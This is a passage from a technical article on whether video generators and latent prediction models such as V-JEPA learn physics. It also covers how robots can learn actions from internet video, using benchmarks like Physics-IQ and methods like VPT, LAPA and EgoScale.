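The models did better when the test cases lay between training examples. When training left out a wide band of middle speeds, balls that should have moved at those speeds moved closer to the fast or slow speeds seen in training. When the gap was narrower, the models mostly got the missing speeds right. They also learned to combine familiar objects in new ways. In a test with falling and colliding objects, people judged 67% of videos of new combinations physically wrong when the model had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training clips also rose tenfold, so the greater variety may not explain all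 of the improvement.

These results are a weaker guide to commercial generators, which are far larger and trained on much more than coloured shapes. Their training data may cover nearly everything in everyday life. But these generators can make similar mistakes. When Motamed and colleagues showed Google's Lumiere a red pool table, it immediately turned the table green, the colour of most pool tables.

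Kang and colleagues also found that a video sometimes lacks the detail needed to predict the outcome. Whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a one-pixel difference, and in such cases the models produced plausible but wrong results. Training on more video at the same resolution would not fix these errors.

### Comparing generated videos with real experiments

Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, tests video generators on real events. The team filmed 66 small experiments twice each from three angles. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. A generator receives up to three seconds of video, or just the last frame, and has to produce the next five seconds. A score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the real one as a second recording of the same experiment.

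In January 2025, the best of eight models scored 29.5. Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, even though its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, not much better than guessing, and 86.9% of the time for one version of Lumiere. When Runway Gen 3, another realistic-looking generator, continued a video of a burning match being lowered into water, it added a candle, which the match then lit.

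Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they followed physics, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a strong relationship. Sora also tended to cut to another shot or move the camera, which lowered its physics score for reasons unrelated to its grasp of physics.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and released a corrected version, *Physics-IQ Verified*. They found unclear or wrong prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos, and irrelevant movement in 59. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and scored each video separately:

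$$s=\frac14\left[\sum_{k=1}^{3}\min\left(1,\frac{o_k}{o_k^{*}}\right)+\min\left(1,\frac{e^{*}}{e}\right)\right]$$

Here $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ measure how well movement in the generated video overlaps with movement in the real one. $o_1$ considers only where things move, $o_2$ considers where and when, and $o_3$ considers where and how much. $e$ is the average squared difference between the two videos' pixels. The starred versions are the same quantities for two real recordings of the experiment. A generated video with no movement would score zero on the first three parts but could still get some credit for the fourth.

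The newest scores come from *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026), which combines results from its own tests with earlier ones. Prompt style varied between models, and the comparison omits Veo.

| Model | Starting from one image | Starting from video |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano, modified | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3 | 46.5 |
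| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | – |
| MAGI-1 | 30.2 | 48.4 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | – |

A video generator's score can depend heavily on things other than physics. Using the original prompts, Rädsch and colleagues scored Sora 2 at 40.6 in October 2025, soon after its release, but at only 15.7 in April 2026. Better prompts then raised the score to 26.5, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement.

A score below 100 does not by itself indicate a perception-rooted gap. People can't produce a five-second video to compare with the model's, and few could predict exactly when each domino will fall. Errors like the one with the candle come closer to fitting the definition, since anyone would notice them.

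Video generators score much better on more lenient tests. WorldModelBench rates whether a video obeys physics, without comparing it with a real recording. Cosmos 3 Nano scored 4.5 out of 5 on this measure, and Kling, a generator from 2024, scored 4.8. But a video can look physically possible and still show the wrong outcome, as when a ball rolls smoothly past the dominoes it should have hit.

### Generators that respond to actions

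Some generators also take actions as input, which partly answers the objection that models learn only from observation. They can learn what happens when someone pushes a cup as well as what usually happens to cups. Most internet video comes without a record of actions, but Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, showed one way to deal with this. Kang and colleagues describe it as inferring the actions from unlabeled videos of games.

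NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, whose two largest versions are near the top of the table, handles language, images, video, sound and actions in one model. It combines a part that reasons one token at a time with a part that generates by diffusion (*Cosmos 3*, 2026). NVIDIA intends it for robots and for making synthetic training data.

Cosmos 3's high scores don't show that it learned physics from training on actions. It differs from the other models in many ways, and Physics-IQ doesn't test whether a model can predict the effect of an action it is given. A better test would start from the same frame each time, vary the direction or force of a push, and check whether the predicted outcome changed correctly.

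### Missing knowledge or bad sampling?

A generator might produce a physically wrong video because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because of the random noise it started from, in which case different noise could have led to a correct video.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* that video generators' physics errors come partly from how videos are sampled. Without changing the generators, they had each one make 16 videos per test and kept the one that best matched the predictions of V-JEPA 2, a separate model that predicts abstract features of video. On the original Physics-IQ benchmark, this raised MAGI-1's score from 55.2 to 60.3 and Sora 2's from 42.3 to 46.4. Also using V-JEPA 2 to steer MAGI-1 during sampling raised its score to 62.0. People found the steered videos only slightly more plausible,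 preferring their physics in 54.9% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

So the generators could produce better videos than they usually did, but another model had to pick them out. When Yuan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL choose instead, MAGI-1's score fell slightly and Sora 2's barely changed. A generator that gets a ball hitting a row of dominoes right once in 16 tries has not learned what will happen. Varied outcomes would be correct for something unpredictable, such as which way a balanced pencil will fall.

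Generators sometimes fail at a task with one prompt but succeed when it is reworded, which is another reason to think they have abilities they don't always show. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to complete symmetrical patterns, its success rate on a single try varied by 40 to 64 percentage points with the wording. With physics, however, a prompt can also give away the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a video simply because the prompt described it falling. The prompts in *Physics-IQ Verified* avoid this by describing the set-up and what starts the event, but not the result.

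Some errors are too consistent to blame on sampling. All 1,400 of Kang and colleagues' test shapes changed to match the training examples because the model had learned the wrong rule, so drawing more samples would hardly have helped.

Experiments with extra training give mixed evidence. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* trained an earlier Cosmos model further on the Physics-IQ experiments, filmed from the centre, then tested it on the same experiments filmed from the sides. The model scored 41.3 when given a single image, compared with about 31 for the original model on the full test. Even training on the outcome of each experiment wasn't enough for the model to reproduce it accurately from a new angle.

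The paper's main method adds slots to the generator that hold a forecast of the scene from a model in the V-JEPA family, and trains the generator to update them. After training on other videos, Cosmos 3 Nano's score rose from 30.2 to 36.0 with basic prompts. Training a small version of Wan 2.2 on the same videos without the slots left its score almost unchanged, which suggests that the design change mattered more than the extra data.

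The generator's internal states then helped to choose among ten candidate videos, which added 1.7 to 5.4 points. The generator seems to have had knowledge that did not always show in its videos, though much of it came from the forecast. With the forecast blanked out, Cosmos 3 Nano's score fell to 16.8, well below the unmodified model's.

A survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that generators capture regularities that correlate with physics, but that they do not enforce physical laws. People catch balls without calculating with Newton's laws, so a generator could also do without exact laws if its regularities held in enough situations. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that whether they hold depends on how well the training videos cover those situations, and that adding more clips of the same kind does little to extend the regularities to other situations.

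## Does predicting abstract features teach physics better than predicting pixels?

A video generator has to account for everything in the frame, so much of what it learns is about appearance. A latent prediction model instead learns to predict an abstract description of the hidden part of a video. The best-known models of this kind are Meta's V-JEPA (video joint-embedding predictive architecture) family. Their supporters think a model can learn more about how objects behave if it doesn't have to produce pixels.

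### How V-JEPA learns

The first V-JEPA trained on two million public videos, without captions or labels. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, describe a training step, which uses a clip of 16 frames covering about three seconds:

1. The training program cuts the clip into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep. For frames 224 pixels on a side, that makes 1,568 blocks.
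2. It hides about 90% of the blocks. A hidden region stays hidden for the whole clip, so the model can't fill it in from a neighbouring frame.
3. A context encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors, or features.
4. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these features and the positions of the hidden blocks. It outputs a predicted vector for each hidden block.
5. A target encoder processes the whole clip and produces the vectors that the predictor should have matched.

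If *x* is the visible part of the clip, *y* the hidden part and Δ the positions of the hidden blocks, the loss is

$$L_{\text{latent}}=\lVert P(E(x),\Delta)-\mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}(y))\rVert_1 .$$

Here *E* is the context encoder, *P* the predictor and $\bar{E}$ the target encoder. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the target as fixed. Masked pixel reconstruction, the method behind a family of models called VideoMAE, also hides most of a clip, but its target is the hidden pixels themselves:

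$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\lVert D(E(x),\Delta)-y\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where *D* is a network that outputs pixel values and the loss is the sum of squared differences.

### How V-JEPA avoids collapse

V-JEPA produces its own targets, so it can reach zero loss without learning anything. This would happen if the encoders gave every clip the same features, because the predictor could then always output those features. Researchers call this collapse. A pixel model can't collapse in this way because the video determines its targets.

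V-JEPA has two defences. Because of the stop-gradient, training never adjusts the target encoder to make its output easier to predict. Instead, the target encoder's weights, $\bar\theta$, slowly follow the context encoder's weights, θ. After each step,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta ,$$

where α is slightly below 1.

Neither defence makes collapse impossible, since constant features would still give a loss of zero. Bardes and colleagues hypothesize that training avoids collapse because the target changes slowly, which lets the predictor stay close to the best one for the current features. Any remaining loss would then come from uncertainty about the target, which the context encoder could reduce only by passing on more information about the video.

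Features can also collapse partially, varying from clip to clip but only in a few ways. *Video Representation Learning with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2024) uses a more direct remedy called variance-covariance regularisation, which penalises features that hardly vary or duplicate one another. This method works without a slowly updated target encoder.

### LeCun's case against pixels

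LeCun, Bardes and their colleagues on V-JEPA argue that a model predicting pixels has to spend capacity on every small detail, including irrelevant or unpredictable ones such as the exact movement of each leaf in the wind. A model predicting features can leave these out.

Unpredictable events cause a further problem. Suppose a ball drops onto the tip of a wedge and is equally likely to roll left, which we call −1, or right, +1. A model that has to output a single number *g* and minimise squared error has an expected loss of

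$$\tfrac12(g-1)^2+\tfrac12(g+1)^2=g^2+1 .$$

This is smallest when *g* is 0, so the model predicts that the ball will go to the middle, where it never goes. If the model outputs pixels, the average of the two outcomes is a blurry image with a faint ball on each side.

Diffusion generators also train on squared error, but they don't produce this blur, because they build a sample over many steps. The table shows an ideal generator working on the wedge problem. The generator starts from a random noise value, here 0.5, and takes ten steps as *t* falls from 1 to 0. At each step, it uses the average of the outcomes consistent with its current value $X_t$. That average is $\tanh(X_t(1-t)/t^2)$.

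| *t* | Current value | Average outcome, given that value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

The first estimate is the same useless average of 0. But because the starting value was slightly positive, each later estimate moves further right, until the ball is fully on the right. Starting from −0.5 would send it left. Half of all starting values are positive, so the generator produces each outcome half the time. The objection about averaging therefore applies to masked pixel reconstruction but not to diffusion.

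V-JEPA's predictor, like VideoMAE's, outputs a single prediction. In the wedge example, every guess from −1 to +1 has the same expected absolute error, so training doesn't push the predictor toward either outcome. V-JEPA can avoid this problem if its features don't record which way the ball rolled. Leaving out unpredictable details is helpful with leaves, but less so when the ball is about to roll off a table.

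Part of LeCun's case does apply to diffusion models. They still use capacity on appearance, and producing detailed images makes planning slow. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the computation for pixel detail is repeated at every predicted step. A planner might try 100 sequences of five actions and refine them over three rounds, which takes 1,500 predictions. At 50 denoising steps per prediction, a generator would have to run its network 75,000 times. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes systems that plan directly in a learned feature space and need no full pixel decoder.

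The two methods can also work together. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared ways of learning features for a diffusion world model. Features learned by latent prediction gave better-looking predictions than features learned from pixels, especially when the generator took only two denoising steps.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is testing his view commercially with a $1.03 billion bet on world models instead of large language models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

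### Reacting to impossible events

The best-known evidence for latent prediction comes from violation-of-expectation tests. Psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one, and treat longer looking at the impossible one as a sign of surprise. For a video model, the measure of surprise is prediction error. V-JEPA predicts the features of upcoming frames from the first frames of a video, and researchers measure how far its predictions are from the features of the actual frames. In a typical impossible video, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out.

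*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, which predicts abstract features, on pairs of matched videos, one physically possible and one impossible. V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs from the IntPhys benchmark, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel, compared with 50% for guessing. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than networks with random weights, as did two vision-language models from 2024 that were asked which video was impossible. On a separate IntPhys test, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online.

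V-JEPA was much better at some kinds of physics than others. On GRASP, it scored 98.1% at judging whether an object had enough support, compared with 58.4% for untrained networks. It was not significantly better than untrained networks at colour constancy, collisions or solidity (the rule that one object can't pass through another). Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and similar interactions may be too rare in the training videos, that the clips may be too short or have too few frames per second, or that a model may need to handle objects to learn how they interact.

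The amount of video mattered little. A model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos, shown repeatedly, still scored over 70% on each property tested in IntPhys. The kind of video mattered more, and a model trained only on short clips of people moving objects scored close to chance.

The GRASP score depends on how the test is run. Garrido and colleagues tried different numbers of initial frames and reported each model's best result on each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports a GRASP score of only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, though that test may also have used a different version of the model.

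### Damaged video and planning

In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) tested whether features are useful as well as whether they reflect physics. They compared four encoders with about 300 million parameters each: V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, and Google's VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching videos with text. They froze each encoder and trained the same kind of probe to recognise actions from its features.

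V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate at every level of noise, blur and similar damage. When the researchers deleted many blocks from each video, it still recognised 46.1% of the actions. VideoPrism recognised 2.7%, although the deletions barely changed its features, so stable features are not necessarily useful. When the videos played backwards, the V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch their answer to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling.

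The researchers then attached a small network to each encoder to predict how a simulated robot's actions would change the features. A planner used these predictions to choose the actions.

| Encoder | Success with clear images | With damaged images | On a task absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.3% | 46.1% | 87.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.7% | 22.2% | 85.0% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
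| VideoPrism | 31.7% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

Using clear images, V-JEPA 2 closed a door in 28 of 30 attempts with a trained predictor and 27 with an untrained one, so good features were enough for that task, without knowledge of what actions do. With simulated snow, V-JEPA 2.1 closed the door in 28 of 30 attempts with a trained predictor and in none with an untrained one. The planner followed a series of target pictures from an expert's demonstration, which made these tasks easier than working towards a single goal. All the encoders had this help, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

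The amount of training video alone doesn't seem to explain these differences. The original V-JEPA was trained on about a tenth as many clips as V-JEPA 2, but recognised actions in the main dataset equally well and was about as sensitive to the direction of time. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders still differed in image resolution, clip length and kinds of training video. They say their results are consistent with an effect of the training objective but don't prove one.

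### What probes find

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues trained probes to tell possible videos from impossible ones using features from the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families and a diffusion generator, LTX-Video. Linear probes used an average of each video's features, while more powerful attentive probes could compare features across time.

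One of their benchmarks, IntPhys2, has more realistic scenes than IntPhys, with moving cameras and changing light. Each scene has two possible and two impossible videos, and a probe gets credit only if it rates both possible videos more plausible than both impossible ones. Random ratings would succeed one time in six. The other benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), uses pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, and a probe has to get both right.

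| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25% | 25% |

With attentive probes, V-JEPA led on MVP, VideoMAE led on IntPhys2, and LTX-Video came last on both. With linear probes, LTX-Video scored highest on MVP and close to the best on IntPhys2. Its features seem to contain a fair amount of information about physics that a linear probe can read, but switching to an attentive probe improved its results less than those of the other models.

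VideoMAE's 7.9-point lead over V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys2 is uncertain. It amounts to about four scenes in a test set of only 51, and V-JEPA 2's score varied a lot between training runs of the probe. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE models of the same size, V-JEPA did significantly better on MVP, but most other differences were too small to be reliable.

Diffusion models did better in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), which used a different probe on IntPhys2. Three diffusion models did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and other encoders, and all classified roughly 55% to 68% of individual videos correctly. A probe on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input did no better than chance, so the models' networks must have produced the information behind their scores.

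### When does prediction error mean surprise?

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, questioned whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error measures surprise at all. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. Each time, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. A ball cannot fall through a solid platform or stop in mid-air over an opening, so a model that has learned this should have a higher error for the impossible ending in each setting.

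| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

On average, V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The results for openings alone would suggest that the model had learned about support, but the results for platforms suggest otherwise. The model may predict that a falling ball will keep falling and largely ignore what is underneath.

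The error was also an unreliable way to detect impossible videos. The researchers chose the threshold that best separated possible from impossible videos in one set of scenes. When they applied it to new scenes, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on a platform. In other tests, repeating a single frame often raised the error, although nothing moved, and changing the colours throughout a clip lowered it.

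V-JEPA 2's features contain some information about which events are physically possible. A linear probe on them identified impossible events in IntPhys2 with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAEv2. Hristov and colleagues conclude that a model can represent physical information even if its prediction error doesn't reliably measure surprise.

The falling-ball experiment covers one kind of event in simple simulated scenes, so it doesn't invalidate V-JEPA's 98% score on IntPhys, which mostly tests whether objects persist and keep their shape. Its result is consistent with Garrido and colleagues' finding that V-JEPA was no better than untrained networks on tests of solidity. But researchers also use prediction errors to choose between generated videos, as Yuan and colleagues did with V-JEPA 2, and this method could favour an impossible video if it shows the wrong kind of motion.

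Part of the problem may be that most tests average the error over a whole frame, so unrelated differences can hide a small violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) marks where and when each violation is visible and measures the error only there.

### Why the results conflict

Most of these studies compare finished models that differ in much more than their prediction target. Bardes and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained the same network on the same videos, with the same blocks hidden, to predict either features or pixels, then used a probe to test how well each version could recognise actions.

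| Test | Trained on features | Trained on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, where objects often give the action away | 73.7% | 68.6% |
| Something-Something v2, which depends on motion | 66.2% | 66.0% |

Predicting features helped with the first test but made almost no difference to the second. On the same motion dataset, Alrasheed and colleagues found an 18.5-point gap between the original V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2. This suggests that most of the gap came from something other than predicting features, perhaps the training videos or the way each model hides parts of them. The controlled comparison also tested object recognition in still images, where the version trained to predict features scored 74.8% and the one trained to predict pixels scored 73.3%, but it did not test physics.

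The results also depend on how a model is tested. MVP draws its physics videos from the three benchmarks that Garrido and colleagues used. VideoMAEv2's prediction error was nearly useless on those benchmarks, yet an attentive probe on its features got 89.9% of MVP pairs right. The probe was trained on about 3,000 labelled pairs, so it may have learned some of the physics itself.

Even studies that both use linear probes can rank models differently. On IntPhys2, Punzo and colleagues found VideoMAEv2 ahead of V-JEPA 2, while Hristov and colleagues found the reverse. The first study graded whole scenes of four videos and the second graded single videos, and each had fewer than 60 test scenes. The choice of layer also matters, because features from V-JEPA 2's middle layers are better for detecting violations than those from its final layers, according to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*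 (2026).

VideoMAE is also a poor stand-in for pixel generation in general. It fills in hidden blocks with a single average answer, so it has the weakness in LeCun's example. Modern generators instead sample from many possible answers, and they are usually much larger. Most of them also work on compressed video, so they don't predict raw pixels. Researchers have often left them out of comparisons because the usual surprise test needs a prediction to compare with the real next frames. *LikePhys* (2025) points out that it isn't obvious how to get such a prediction from a text-prompted generator. The evidence therefore favours latent prediction over masked pixel reconstruction, particularly for planning, but there is much less evidence on whether it beats diffusion.

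### Training on what a child sees

If the prediction target doesn't determine how well a model learns physics, the kind of video it trains on might. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. They then measured the model's surprise on IntPhys2, where people score 96.4% and guessing gives 50%.

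| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | The same children's videos | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional videos | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

Neither the children's videos nor more than 3,000 times as much video helped. But every model scored close to chance, so the test can't show much about which data or objective is better. An easier benchmark such as IntPhys might have shown differences between the models, since V-JEPA had done well on it after training on only 128 hours of video.

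The recordings also cover only about 3% of the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake, and they don't capture what the children were trying to do or what they felt when they touched something. Ellen Su and colleagues think data on movement and action may be essential, because children can compare what they did with what they saw happen next.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) offers some support for adding such data. It found that a latent model's prediction targets affect which physical quantities a probe can read from its features. In recordings from real robots, a probe could still read force after training when the model both received force as an input and had to predict it.

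## Can internet video replace data from robots?

Robot recordings that include motor commands are scarce, because a person usually has to operate the robot by remote control to make them. Internet video is plentiful and shows people cooking, folding and repairing almost anything, so many researchers hope that robots can learn mainly from it. But most of it is action-free, and leaves out:

- the motor commands, or a person's muscle signals, behind each movement
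- the forces involved, since a hand holding a glass can look the same whether it grips lightly or twice as hard
- touch, such as the faint slip that makes someone tighten their grip
- the outcomes of actions that nobody took

The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, contrasts the abundance of video and audio online with the supply of force and touch data.

### How a habit can look like physics

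To plan, a robot needs to know how likely each next state $s'$ is if it takes action *a* in state *s*, written $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A model that learns only from action-free video learns something else:

$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often the people in the videos choose action $a$ in state $s$. The model learns an average over their choices, so its predictions reflect both physics and those people's habits.

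Suppose white and brown eggs are equally strong. A gentle grip cracks 1% of them and a firm grip cracks 40%, but the two grips look the same on video. The person in the videos usually grips white eggs gently and is less careful with brown ones.

| Egg | Gentle grips | Firm grips | Share that crack in the videos | Share that crack if a robot always grips firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95% | 40% |
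| Brown | 50% | 50% | 0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 40% = 20.5% | 40% |

A model trained only on the videos will predict that brown eggs are about seven times as likely to crack as white ones. This prediction will hold for further videos of the same person, so more of them won't correct the mistake. But a robot that relies on the model and grips white eggs firmly will break 40% of them instead of 3%. And if nobody in the videos ever squeezes an egg as hard as possible, that action has a weight of zero in the sum, and the videos contain no information about its effect.

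A few measurements could fix much of this. If someone measured how often the person uses each grip, and knew that colour makes no difference to strength, the two averages would give two equations:

$$0.95x+0.05y=0.0295,\qquad 0.5x+0.5y=0.205$$

The solution gives the correct values, *x* = 0.01 for a gentle grip and *y* = 0.40 for a firm one. So a large amount of action-free video can become useful once a small amount of other data provides some information about the actions. Researchers have tried four main ways to do this.

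### Inferring the actions with a second model

OpenAI tried the most direct method in the video game Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action this way is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

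They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, and trained another model to imitate the players. At first this model made a crafting table, an early milestone in the game, about once every five hours, while the paid players made more than five an hour. After further training on videos of the early game, and then reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people. A model trained by reinforcement learning without the videos never learned to collect wood reliably.

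The method needed surprisingly few labels. In a smaller experiment, the imitating model stopped improving once the inverse dynamics model had been trained on about 100 hours of labelled play. But Minecraft is an easy case, because the players and the model use the same keyboard and mouse controls, and the game has no grip forces that a video would fail to show. A model that has learned to infer a robot arm's commands can't simply label a video of a human hand.

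### Learning codes for actions

A latent action model does without labels at first and invents its own codes for actions. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, developed a method called LAPA that works in four steps:

1. An encoder compares a frame with a later one and describes the change with a short code from a fixed vocabulary.
2. A decoder receives the earlier frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame. Training the two together makes the code represent what changed.
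3. The encoder labels the whole video collection with codes. A vision-language model then learns to predict the code from the current frame and an instruction.
4. The researchers replace the part of the model that outputs codes with one that outputs robot movements, and train it on a small set of labelled robot recordings.

LAPA was compared with other methods on a simulated robot that pushes blocks. In two of the tests, the models first trained on 181,000 recordings from the same simulation. In the third, they trained on 440,000 recordings of real robots and had to transfer what they had learned to the simulation. The table shows success rates with familiar objects.

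| Initial training | Same simulation, then 1,000 labelled recordings | Same simulation, then 7,000 labelled recordings of one kind of task | Real robots, then 1,000 labelled simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 27.2% | 15.6% |
| Generate a video of the task, then infer its actions | 22.0% | 20.8% | 13.6% |
| Actions inferred by a second model, as in VPT | 44.0% | 72.0% | 18.0% |
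| LAPA's codes | 62.0% | 73.2% | 33.6% |
| True actions | 77.0% | 77.0% | 64.8% |

When the initial recordings came from the same simulation, LAPA achieved about three quarters of the improvement that true actions gave with 1,000 labelled recordings, and over 90% with 7,000. When they came from real robots, it achieved little more than a third. These estimates are rough because some success rates have standard errors of more than ten percentage points. VPT did about as well as LAPA with 7,000 labelled recordings, so LAPA's codes seem most useful when labels are scarce.

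On a real robot arm, LAPA scored about six points higher than OpenVLA, a leading model at the time that had trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations with recorded actions. A version of LAPA that trained first on human videos alone also beat one that trained first on a large set of robot recordings.

A code can represent any change between two frames, whatever caused it. Ye and colleagues found that some codes captured movements of the camera. Those codes may be useful for navigation, but they contain no information about how a robot arm should pick up a cup.

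Later methods try to make the codes more relevant. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) learns them from changes in depth and in abstract visual features, instead of pixels, across several future frames. *ReLAP* (2026) trains on sequences of actions, so each prediction builds on the model's own earlier ones. This matters for robots because a small error in one movement changes the starting point for the next.

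### Tracking people's hands

If a camera can see someone's hands, software can estimate the position of each joint and treat its movement as the action. Egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person acting, suits this well. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset to record *EgoDex*, 829 hours of video of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, with precise finger tracking.

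NVIDIA worked on a much larger scale in *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video, mostly from everyday places such as homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the camera's movement and the positions of 21 points on each hand, then converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The model learned to predict these angles and the wrist's movement.

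The researchers trained models on five amounts of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and measured how well each predicted hand movements in new videos. The error closely followed

$$L=0.024-0.003\ln D .$$

The paper defines *D* as the number of hours of video, but the predicted error would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. If *D* is in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the tested range, and each doubling of the video reduces it by about 0.002. Even then, the line reaches zero at around three million hours, so it must flatten before that.

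More human video also improved the robot's performance. After further training on robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, models were scored on how much they completed of five difficult tasks, such as sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 for the model trained on 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 for the one trained on 20,000 hours. Models that learned only wrist movements, without the details of the fingers, did badly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon.

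An intermediate training stage greatly reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed for a new task. In this stage, the model trained on 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings of similar tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. It then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. It succeeded 55% of the time on a task with bottles. Models that skipped either the large video collection or the intermediate stage failed at both tasks.

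EgoScale shows that human video can teach a robot a great deal, but its videos are unlike most of what is online. Most internet clips are not filmed from the viewpoint of the person acting, and objects often hide the fingers. The method is also best suited to robots with humanlike hands. *Imitating What Works* (2026) notes that copying hand poses is much less effective for a gripper with two parallel jaws, and treats finding a suitable grasp and moving the object afterwards as separate problems.

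### Watching first, then adding a little robot data

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from internet video before it learns from robot actions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder to predict abstract features of video, using more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor takes the features of the current frame, the arm's position and a movement, and predicts the features of the next frame.

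To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. A planner tries possible movements in the predictor and looks for those whose predicted features are closest to the goal picture's. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

This worked on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Meta announced success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up new objects and placing them elsewhere. The researchers supplied pictures of intermediate goals for these longer tasks.

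The encoder could learn what to notice in a scene from the million hours of internet video, but the model learned the effects of the robot's movements from the 62 hours of robot data. The success rates alone don't show how much the large video collection contributed. In separate tests of recognising actions and objects, increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million clips raised average accuracy by one percentage point, and enlarging the model raised it by 1.5 points.

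### Making the video instead of finding it

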